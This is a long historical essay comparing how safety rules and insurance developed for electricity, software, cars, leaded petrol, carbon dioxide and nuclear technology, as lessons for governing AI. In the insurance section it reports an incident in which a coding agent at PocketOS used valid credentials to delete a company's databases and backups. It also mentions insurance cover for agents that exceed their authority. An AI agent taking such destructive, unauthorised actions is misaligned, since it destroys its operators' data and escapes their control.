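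Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a response centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and warn other users. CERT helped people share what they learned, which river engineers had found hard to do, but it had no power to keep unsafe products off the market.

The closest equivalent to UL in computing was a Pentagon programme that graded systems against criteria published in 1983, known as the Orange Book. Its evaluations could take years, and the maker had often released a newer version by the time they finished. A socket stays the same after it is approved, but a software company may change its program every few weeks. Software also has to withstand attackers who look for whatever the tests missed, whereas faults in wiring are accidental.

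Companies added much of computer security to systems already in use. Web browsers began encrypting traffic in the mid-1990s, when shoppers wanted to send card numbers over a network built without encryption. In early 2002, after a series of damaging worms, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features to train its programmers in security and search for flaws. Such repairs protect only people who install them, and new machines often have to keep working with old ones, so insecure methods can survive for years.

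Software makers also had less to lose from faulty software than their customers did. Their licences usually disclaim liability or limit it to roughly the price of the product, and American courts have generally not let buyers recover purely financial losses by suing for negligence. This left insurers with little leverage. A fire insurer could object to unapproved sockets because the owner could buy another brand, but a cyber insurer could hardly refuse every business that used Windows.

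### What cyber insurers could not see

The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow protection and low limits. Insurers then gradually removed digital losses from their general policies and sold separate cover for them. Large breaches between 2013 and 2017, including those at Target and Equifax, gave insurers more data for setting prices.

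Insurance did much less for computer security. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for shallow precautions and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers may even have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. An article in Lawfare uses the same history to caution people who expect legal liability to make AI companies safer, since those companies would face the penalty through their liability insurers rather than directly.

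CSIS is inconsistent about this record. It argues at one point that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but later accepts that they "priced risk without disciplining it". Its evidence better supports the second view. Insurers relied largely on what customers told them, whereas UL had tested the actual device. The insurers also never pooled their incident records systematically or agreed on standards that an outsider could audit.

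Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones when attackers' methods change quickly. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

Even the total losses are uncertain. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, mostly from fraud. For 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives an FBI figure of $893 million for fraud that used AI. Both figures cover only losses that victims reported and exclude what companies spent on security.

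### When insurance can improve safety

Electrical fires were frequent enough to count, small enough for insurers to cover, and often traceable to a particular building's wiring. Insurers can improve safety most easily when losses have these features.

Insurers can tell whether a precaution works when losses are frequent. In the example of the mills, a rule that cut fires from 20 a year to 10 would show results almost at once. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a new rule halves that, the chance of seeing no disaster in 50 years rises only from 61% to 78%. An insurer that saw none in that time would still know very little about whether the rule had helped.

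Insurers have too little incentive to prevent disasters that would do more harm than their policies cover. An insurer that has sold a $50 million policy saves at most $50 million by preventing a disaster, however much harm the disaster would do to everyone else. Insurers also cannot charge riskier customers more unless someone can show who caused a loss. After a cyberattack, the fault may lie with the software maker, the firm that failed to install a security update, or an attacker nobody can find.

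CSIS reports that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria of insurability outright in a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. Insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. The Morris worm also spread losses this way in 1988, so the difference between AI and cyber risk is one of degree, although CSIS argues that cyber losses don't spread between companies like this. The size of a typical AI claim is also hard to predict. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's false statements, while Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion.

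Trout thinks insurers could add the most to safety where losses are rare and catastrophic, rather than small and frequent. Companies already have market reasons to avoid selling products that often hurt their customers, but they have much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that would harm outsiders and cost more than the company is worth. He doesn't expect insurers to take on this role by themselves, so he proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

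The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, on the model of nuclear power. CSIS objects that reactors are few and in known places, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This objection is weaker against Trout's plan, which would cover a few developers rather than all their customers. The larger difficulty is that insurers would have no past catastrophes to use in setting premiums. Trout's plan would also need a government mandate, whereas fire insurers had enough to gain from electrical safety standards to start work on them without one.

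### Insurers and AI in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by seeking permission to exclude it from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, had proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS, which describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal", cites a press report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests.

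So far, insurers have mostly threatened to withdraw coverage for AI rather than withdrawn it. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the right to use it, but Bloomberg Law describes the actual rollout as limited. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, reprinted in Hindustan Times). *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), published in December by the London law firm Stewarts, finds that exclusions for autonomous AI attacks are not yet common in cyber insurance. Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover losses caused by AI, though Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on such a claim.

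Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is resisting the exclusions. In October 2026, the head of its brokerage business wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere. Marsh's chief executive predicted "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh negotiates for the companies that buy insurance, so it has a commercial reason to want broad cover.

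Excluding AI risk from insurance has a less obvious effect on safety than on buyers. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. These policies may pay for losses without requiring any precautions, which creates moral hazard. An exclusion would at least make a company bear its own losses, which would give it a reason to be careful if it had enough money to pay for the harm.

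A few insurers are trying something closer to the electrical model. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Insurers often test how frequently a system fails before they cover it, so buying a policy can resemble an audit. But Munich Re and AIUC each offer at most $50 million of cover per customer, and OpenAI has reportedly obtained only up to $300 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the billions in cover the largest developers would be willing to buy are not available anywhere.

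AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, raise a further problem because most cyber policies are written for break-ins. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used valid credentials to delete the firm's databases and backups in nine seconds. A standard cyber policy might not have paid, because nobody had broken in. Verisk is considering exclusions for agents, while the insurer Cowbell has announced a policy that covers agents that exceed their authority. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy will be available from January 2027. Cowbell will sell it to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. Those businesses can restrict what an agent can access, but they have little say in how developers build the model behind it.

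## The motor car and its three harms

People notice boiler explosions, electrical fires and car crashes when they happen. But cars have also done slower damage through the lead and carbon dioxide in their exhaust. A history of car safety that covered only crashes would miss this damage and mislead readers about how long people took to deal with the car's dangers.

### Crashes and the focus on drivers

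The US Federal Highway Administration has figures for road deaths and miles travelled going back to 1900. This selection comes from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025):

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 36,399 | 5.1 |
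| 1970 | 53,816 | 4.9 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 3.4 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 32,999 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 1.3 |

As with steamboats, total deaths rose for decades while each mile became safer. Deaths per mile peaked in 1909 and had fallen by almost 90% by 1960, but Americans were by then driving about 280 times as far as in 1909. Annual deaths peaked at 55,600 in 1972. Progress has stalled since 2010. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as 15 years earlier.

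Governments acted on crashes early, but they mostly tried to change how people drove. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901. Other states followed with traffic rules and driving licences, and cities put police and signals at junctions. In December 1924 Herbert Hoover, then Commerce Secretary, held a national conference on street safety that led to model traffic laws. Safety campaigners talked about engineering, education and enforcement, but they usually used "engineering" to mean better roads.

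Blaming drivers suited the carmakers, as blaming operators had suited boilermakers. Most crashes do involve a driver's mistake, but the design of the car helps determine whether the people inside survive the crash. When a car hits a tree, it stops and its occupants keep moving until they hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash, studied people who lived through long falls and published his findings in 1942. He concluded that the body can withstand large forces if something spreads them out. Seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns work on this principle. Ford offered some of these features in 1956, but the industry took the disappointing sales as proof that buyers would not pay for safety.

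In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs. General Motors (GM) hired private detectives to look into his personal life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer, and President Johnson signed it in September. The Act allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars for the first time.

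Nader probably brought the law forward, but other events helped. Senate hearings on car safety had begun before his book came out. Road deaths had also risen by 40% between 1961 and 1966, and the death rate per mile had risen by 12% after falling for decades. Government tests in 1972 found that the Chevrolet Corvair, his most famous example and the subject of his first chapter, handled no worse than similar cars. His wider argument, that carmakers could protect people in a crash and had chosen not to, has held up much better.

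The first federal vehicle safety standard took effect in 1968, according to *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, a press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets these standards. By then almost 1.6 million people had died on American roads.

### How many lives the standards saved

In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that safety technology prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. They attribute 552,174 of the lives saved, or 64%, to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. The press release about the study attributes the whole total to the standards.

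To make such estimates, analysts work out how much a device reduces the chance of death in a crash, then calculate how many more people would have died without it. For instance, if seat belts halve the risk and 1,000 belted people die in crashes in a year, belts saved about 1,000 others.

Much of the benefit came long after 1968 because most people did not wear their seat belts at first. Fewer than 15% wore them in 1983, when safety technology saved an estimated 4,275 lives. By 2007 over 80% did, and the estimate had risen to 30,457. Some of this increase came from newer devices such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but belts mattered most. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an earlier NHTSA study that credited belts with more than half of the lives saved up to 2012. State laws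 from the mid-1980s onwards led many people to wear them. The vehicle standards therefore needed rules for drivers to achieve their full effect, and those rules depended on cars having belts.

### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the standards had saved any lives overall. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner. If a belt makes a crash less dangerous, a driver has less reason to avoid one. Suppose a device halves the chance that a crash kills the driver, who then drives fast enough to crash twice as often. The driver's risk of death is the same as before, but pedestrians are in more danger. His statistics seemed to show something like this. One of his critics, Robertson, wrote in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977)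 that Peltzman had found that extra deaths outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

The long-term figures make this look plausible. Deaths per mile fell by about 4% a year between 1920 and 1960, before there were federal vehicle standards, and by about 3.5% a year between 1968 and 2008, when standards were in force. But the earlier decline might have slowed without the standards once most roads were paved and most junctions had signals, so the trend alone cannot settle the question.

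Later studies mostly found that drivers offset only part of the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but much larger gains from engineering. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. The best support for Peltzman comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, but racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to turn extra safety into speed. Peltzman himself later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, though he stood by the theory and noted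 that the size of the effect was still disputed.

Maheshri and Winston (2026) have revived the argument in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They object that crash data leave out everyone who avoided a crash. Cautious people are more likely to wear belts, and belted people may drive differently, so researchers cannot work out how belts affect total deaths by comparing survivors with victims. Studies based on crashes or crash tests find that belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10%.

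Risk-taking may not explain the whole gap, because some of the state studies measure the effect of a belt law, which changes the habits of only some drivers. If a law raised belt use from 40% to 60%, and a belt cut each wearer's risk by 45%, deaths would fall by only about 11% even if nobody drove differently. Maheshri and Winston also point out that road deaths fell by just 2% between 2000 and 2023, while belt use rose from roughly 70% to 92%. But Americans drove 18% more miles in 2023 than in 2000, and the death rate per mile fell by about 18%. If belts cut each wearer's risk by 45%, the increase in use would explain a fall of at most 14%. These national figures are therefore compatible with the larger estimates, although many other things changed over the same period.

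The figure of 552,174 lives saved is best read as an upper estimate, because it leaves out any riskier driving that the standards encouraged. Even if such driving had offset half the benefit, the standards would have saved about 276,000 people.

### Leaded petrol

Early petrol engines "knocked" when part of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment, which wasted power and kept designers from building more efficient engines. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at GM discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon stopped the knocking, for about a penny a gallon. *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), describes how several scientists privately warned GM about the danger. One called the compound "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the risk to the public, Midgley replied that GM had considered it seriously but had no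 experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Dozens went to hospital and at least five died. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17 deaths in total, including earlier ones at other plants, and about 124 articles on the controversy in New York's daily newspapers. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and New Jersey's labour commission closed the Bayway plant. Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions and washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

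The deaths drew attention to the dangers of concentrated lead vapour in factories and of small amounts of lead in city air. Companies could solve the factory problem with enclosed equipment and better ventilation, but the danger to the public was harder to demonstrate. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech by Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, who predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". His prediction proved accurate over the next 50 years.

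On 20 May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference of more than 100 people from industry and public health. A Standard Oil executive called the lead additive a gift from heaven, and the companies insisted that nothing else would work. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, told GM's research chief that thousands of things would be better than lead. The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but dropped them from the programme, and the conference ended after one day.

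Kovarik shows from company papers that GM and Standard Oil knew of alternatives to lead, including ethyl alcohol and benzene. He is less convincing on whether these could have replaced lead at a similar price. Alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel, whereas a few grams of lead per gallon were enough, and benzene is itself toxic. But the companies' claim that no alternative existed was false.

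A committee of medical experts then had a few months to decide whether the fuel was safe. It relied on a small study of drivers and garage workers, and on a test by the manufacturer suggesting that most of the lead stayed inside the engine. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee warned that its study had been short and that wide use might create new hazards, and it said that research must continue.

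For the next 40 years, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, who had a conflict of interest. He was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a university laboratory that the industry funded. He argued that everyone had always had some lead in their bodies, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. He based these thresholds on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead. He looked for obvious symptoms, so he would not have found subtle damage to a child's brain.

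Kehoe's theory also assumed that ordinary people carried a natural amount of lead. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered that they didn't while trying to measure the age of the Earth. He needed to measure lead in meteorites precisely, but lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating the samples. After building a laboratory clean enough to exclude it, he realised that earlier scientists had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times more lead than it would naturally. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, but samples of old Arctic ice later confirmed his findings. AI Impacts rates his case low as an example of early action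 on a future problem, and the harm had already been building up for 40 years.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the first American health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, and the courts upheld it in 1976. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, emphasise in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) how much it depended on independent scientists. Smog rules also helped. Most new cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, which needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins the catalyst. Average blood lead in the United States fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980. Leaded petrol had almost disappeared from American filling stations by the late 1980s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

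The sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans then alive by an average of 2.6 points, or about 824 million points in total. The total is approximate because they had no national blood surveys from before 1976 and inferred earlier exposure from petrol sales. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide, mainly by reducing heart disease. That figure depends on modelling and is much less certain than a count of crash victims, but if it is even roughly right, leaded petrol at its worst may have killed about as many people each year as road crashes do now.

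### Carbon dioxide

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued from temperature records that burning fuel was already warming the planet. Both expected the warming to be pleasant. In 1965, the year Nader's book and Patterson's paper came out, science advisers warned President Johnson that fossil fuels could change the climate markedly by 2000.

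Binding limits on carbon dioxide from cars came more than 40 years after that warning. In 1975 Congress required better fuel economy to save oil, and this also reduced carbon dioxide per mile. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the EPA could regulate carbon dioxide from cars, and the first limits applied to 2012 models. In 2025 the agency moved to repeal them. Carbon dioxide is harder to deal with than lead because it comes from burning the fuel, not from an additive. Any country that cuts its emissions also pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

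### Why visible accidents drew effort first

Here are the American safety lags for the three harms, counting only national rules on the car or its fuel:

| Harm | Wide use | First effective rule | Safety lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | about 1920 | 1968 | about 48 years |
| Lead in petrol | about 1930 | 1976 | about 46 years |
| Carbon dioxide | about 1920 | 2012 | about 92 years |

The starting dates are rough, and the figure for crashes covers only vehicle design. If state traffic laws count, the lag for crashes is negative, because Connecticut's speed limit came almost 20 years before cars were in wide use. On vehicle design alone, the lag was as long for crashes as for lead, so a visible harm makes people do something but doesn't guarantee that they will address its causes quickly. By the time federal standards arrived, American states and cities had been policing roads and licensing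 drivers for decades. Over most of the same period, hardly anyone outside the industry was studying lead in petrol.

The two dangers from lead make a closer comparison, because they came from the same substance. When a few workers died at Bayway, a prosecutor opened an investigation and officials closed the plant within weeks. Public exposure harmed millions, but effective regulation took half a century. The workers were identifiable, had unmistakable symptoms, and had all handled the same chemical. A child who lost two or three IQ points showed no symptoms, and no doctor could have traced the loss to passing cars.

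Small losses still add up across a population. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100, and about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone lost 2.6 points, about 3.4% would score below 70. In a population of 100 million, that is roughly 1.1 million more people. This is a diffuse harm, spread over so many people or years that no single accident reveals it. Finding it usually means comparing people who were exposed with people who were not. But by the 1950s almost every American was breathing lead, so Patterson had to look for his comparison in ice that formed before the industrial age.

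Counting accident-prevention work can therefore make a society look more careful than it was. By 1925 the United States had traffic police, new licensing laws and a national conference on street safety, but none of these addressed leaded gasoline, which federal health officials were about to allow back on sale. NHTSA's estimates of lives saved also cover only crashes. Conversely, a study of lead alone would miss the large fall in deaths per mile. Comparisons between cars and AI should therefore match the type of harm. Work on preventing crashes is a reasonable precedent for AI failures that cause sudden, obvious damage, but a poor one for harms that build up slowly across a population.

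## Safety work before the first accident in nuclear technology and recombinant DNA

Scientists warned General Motors about lead before leaded petrol went on sale, but they had no control over the factories or the money. The physicists who worried about fission in 1939 and the biologists who worried about gene splicing in 1974 were better placed to act before anyone was killed. Few people understood either subject well enough to calculate its dangers, or even name them, and most of those who did worked in a small number of laboratories. Governments paid for much of the biology and soon for nearly all of the physics, so they could attach conditions.

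### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron breaks up a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, each of those can break up another nucleus, and the number of nuclei split doubles at every step. The eightieth doubling alone would split nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard realised that this could make a bomb. He patented the idea by 1934 and, as AI Impacts recounts, got the British military to accept the patent as a secret by 1936. However, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds that the patent played no part in Britain's later decision to take atomic weapons seriously.

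Szilard did not know which element would work until January 1939, when news spread that German chemists had split uranium. By then he had no job or home, according to the historian Spencer Weart, but he was the only person who had been concentrating on nuclear energy for more than five years. He lost that lead almost at once, because Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

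In March, experiments in New York showed that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Fermi wanted to publish, but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, outvoted him. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes how Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results too. His team published in *Nature* in March and April, and the New York physicists then published their own results. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a weapons project followed.

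Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements of graphite as a possible moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, and the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what we now call plutonium. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, *Physics Today*, 1976), the physicists' self-censorship, which no law required, took more than a year from the first attempt to become fairly complete.

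Ord thinks that withholding Fermi's measurements of graphite probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water, which came from a single plant that the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern values and found that German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The best American graphite had 1.4 parts per million, mainly because its makers could get very pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. German physicists misunderstood some of their results, but they were right that their graphite was unusable. Fermi's figures might have led them to seek a purer supply, but Soviet physicists published accurate figures that the Germans apparently never noticed.

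Holding back Turner's paper probably did little to slow Germany either, because German physicists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. It may have slowed the Soviet Union, whose scientists learned of the plutonium route from spies in 1943.

Soviet spies obtained perhaps 10,000 pages of documents on the bomb even after the American government took over the work, which should have made secrecy easier. The documents may have saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The American government spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb in three years, and Ord's breakdown shows that 80% of the project's cost went to two sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford. Soviet physicists had already guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known names had disappeared from the journals.

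Szilard also helped start the American project by arranging the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. He reasonably feared that Hitler would otherwise be the only leader with atomic weapons. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known this. The case interests people concerned about AI because Szilard foresaw a technology years ahead and acted. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a 72-page study by Katja Grace to check whether he had reduced the risk (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). His foresight is well documented, but his efforts at secrecy gained little time, and the project he helped start led to an arms race.

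### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion heated enough fresh air to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, recalled that he worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

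The best-known written version of the calculation is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946. They finished it a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the calculation in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Heated air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when the hot nuclei heat the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

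Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst case, in which any two nuclei that touched would react and each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that could go into heating the air. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. A safety factor above 1 means that the air cools and the reaction dies out.

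It stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the abstract, which gives a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees. A real bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where fusion is far rarer and the margin is therefore wider than 60%. A small pocket of hot air would not be enough, because the particles that carry the energy would fly out of it. By the physicists' figures, a bomb would have to fission well over 1,000 tonnes of material to heat a large enough volume, while the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

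They also found that in a large enough fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry away still more of the electrons' energy, an effect related to Compton scattering. Even so, they ended by asking for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and found them lower than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data mattered.

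LA-602 gives a safety margin but no probability. The famous probability comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at "slightly less" than one in three million. Other accounts put the figure at three in a million, nine times as high. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces that version to the physicist H. C. Dudley, who revived the story in 1975. Buck's article seems to support Dudley's figure. It gives three in a million as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculated risk as slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a one in three million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 770 expected deaths, and a three in a million chance to about 6,900.

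Bethe rejected both figures. He replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition. He had sounded less certain just after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In March 1946 he also called the public's concern "very well taken" (Bethe 1946). Teller had written to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then had required extrapolating further from known facts.

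Ord objects that the physicists could have made a mistake. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the physicists wanted the bomb to work. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 5 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would do nothing, and the bomb exploded with three times the expected force. Ord thinks an independent team should have checked the ignition problem, and another should have been assigned to argue against going ahead.

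The chance that the calculation was wrong matters more than the odds it gave. Suppose the physicists were 99.9% sure their argument was sound, and would have put the chance of ignition at 1 in 100 if it was not. The overall risk would have been 1 in 100,000, which is 30 times the figure Horgan reports. But Castle Bravo is an imperfect comparison. Its designers had to predict an exact yield, whereas LA-602 only had to show that ignition was impossible, and could assume the worst wherever there was doubt. A threefold error in the fusion rate would have overturned its result at 116 billion degrees but not at the temperatures a bomb could produce. Its conclusion was probably more reliable than Ord implies, though he is right about the lack of outside review.

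### Preventing accidental detonation

The designers of nuclear weapons also had to make sure that a bomb would not go off in a crash or a fire. Early crews kept a vital part out of the weapon until they were in flight. By the late 1950s the United States was building sealed weapons that were always complete, so safety had to come from the design.

A nuclear explosion requires the conventional explosives around the core to go off in a precise pattern. Designers therefore try to ensure that if a bullet or a fire sets off the explosives at a single point, the blast scatters the core instead of compressing it. The American standard allows at most a one in a million chance that such an accident releases nuclear energy equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT. Designers also protect the firing circuits from stray electricity with strong switches that let power through only after receiving a signal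 that an accident is very unlikely to produce. They make other essential parts deliberately weak, so that a fire disables those parts before it can damage the strong switches. Many newer weapons use explosives that are hard to set off by accident.

Some of this work came only after accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons safety engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 set off the bombs' conventional explosives and scattered plutonium. Engineers developed the system of strong switches and weak parts in the years that followed.

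The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That record is reassuring, but 32 accidents are too few to confirm that the weapons met a standard of one in a million per accident. Even if each accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none occurred. Several of the accidents also involved weapons without their nuclear cores, which makes the record weaker evidence, so confidence in the standard has to come from analysing the design.

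### Reactor licences and the first risk studies

Nuclear power is a rare case in which a binding safety rule came before wide use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors but required them to get a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build one and then a licence to operate it. If wide use began in the mid-1970s, when reactors supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity, the safety lag was about minus 20 years.

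Experts had been advising the government on reactor safety since 1947, when Teller became chairman of a safeguards committee. The committee's rule of thumb was that the distance in miles between a reactor and the public should be one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 1,000-kilowatt research reactor needed about a third of a mile, but a modern power station producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need more than 17 miles, which is impractical near the cities that use the electricity. Companies instead put reactors inside strong, airtight containment buildings.

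The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a conflict of interest in licensing reactors because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1956 its own advisers said they had too little evidence that Fermi 1, a proposed reactor near Detroit, would be safe. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but this did not harm the public. Congress separated the AEC's two jobs in 1974 by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

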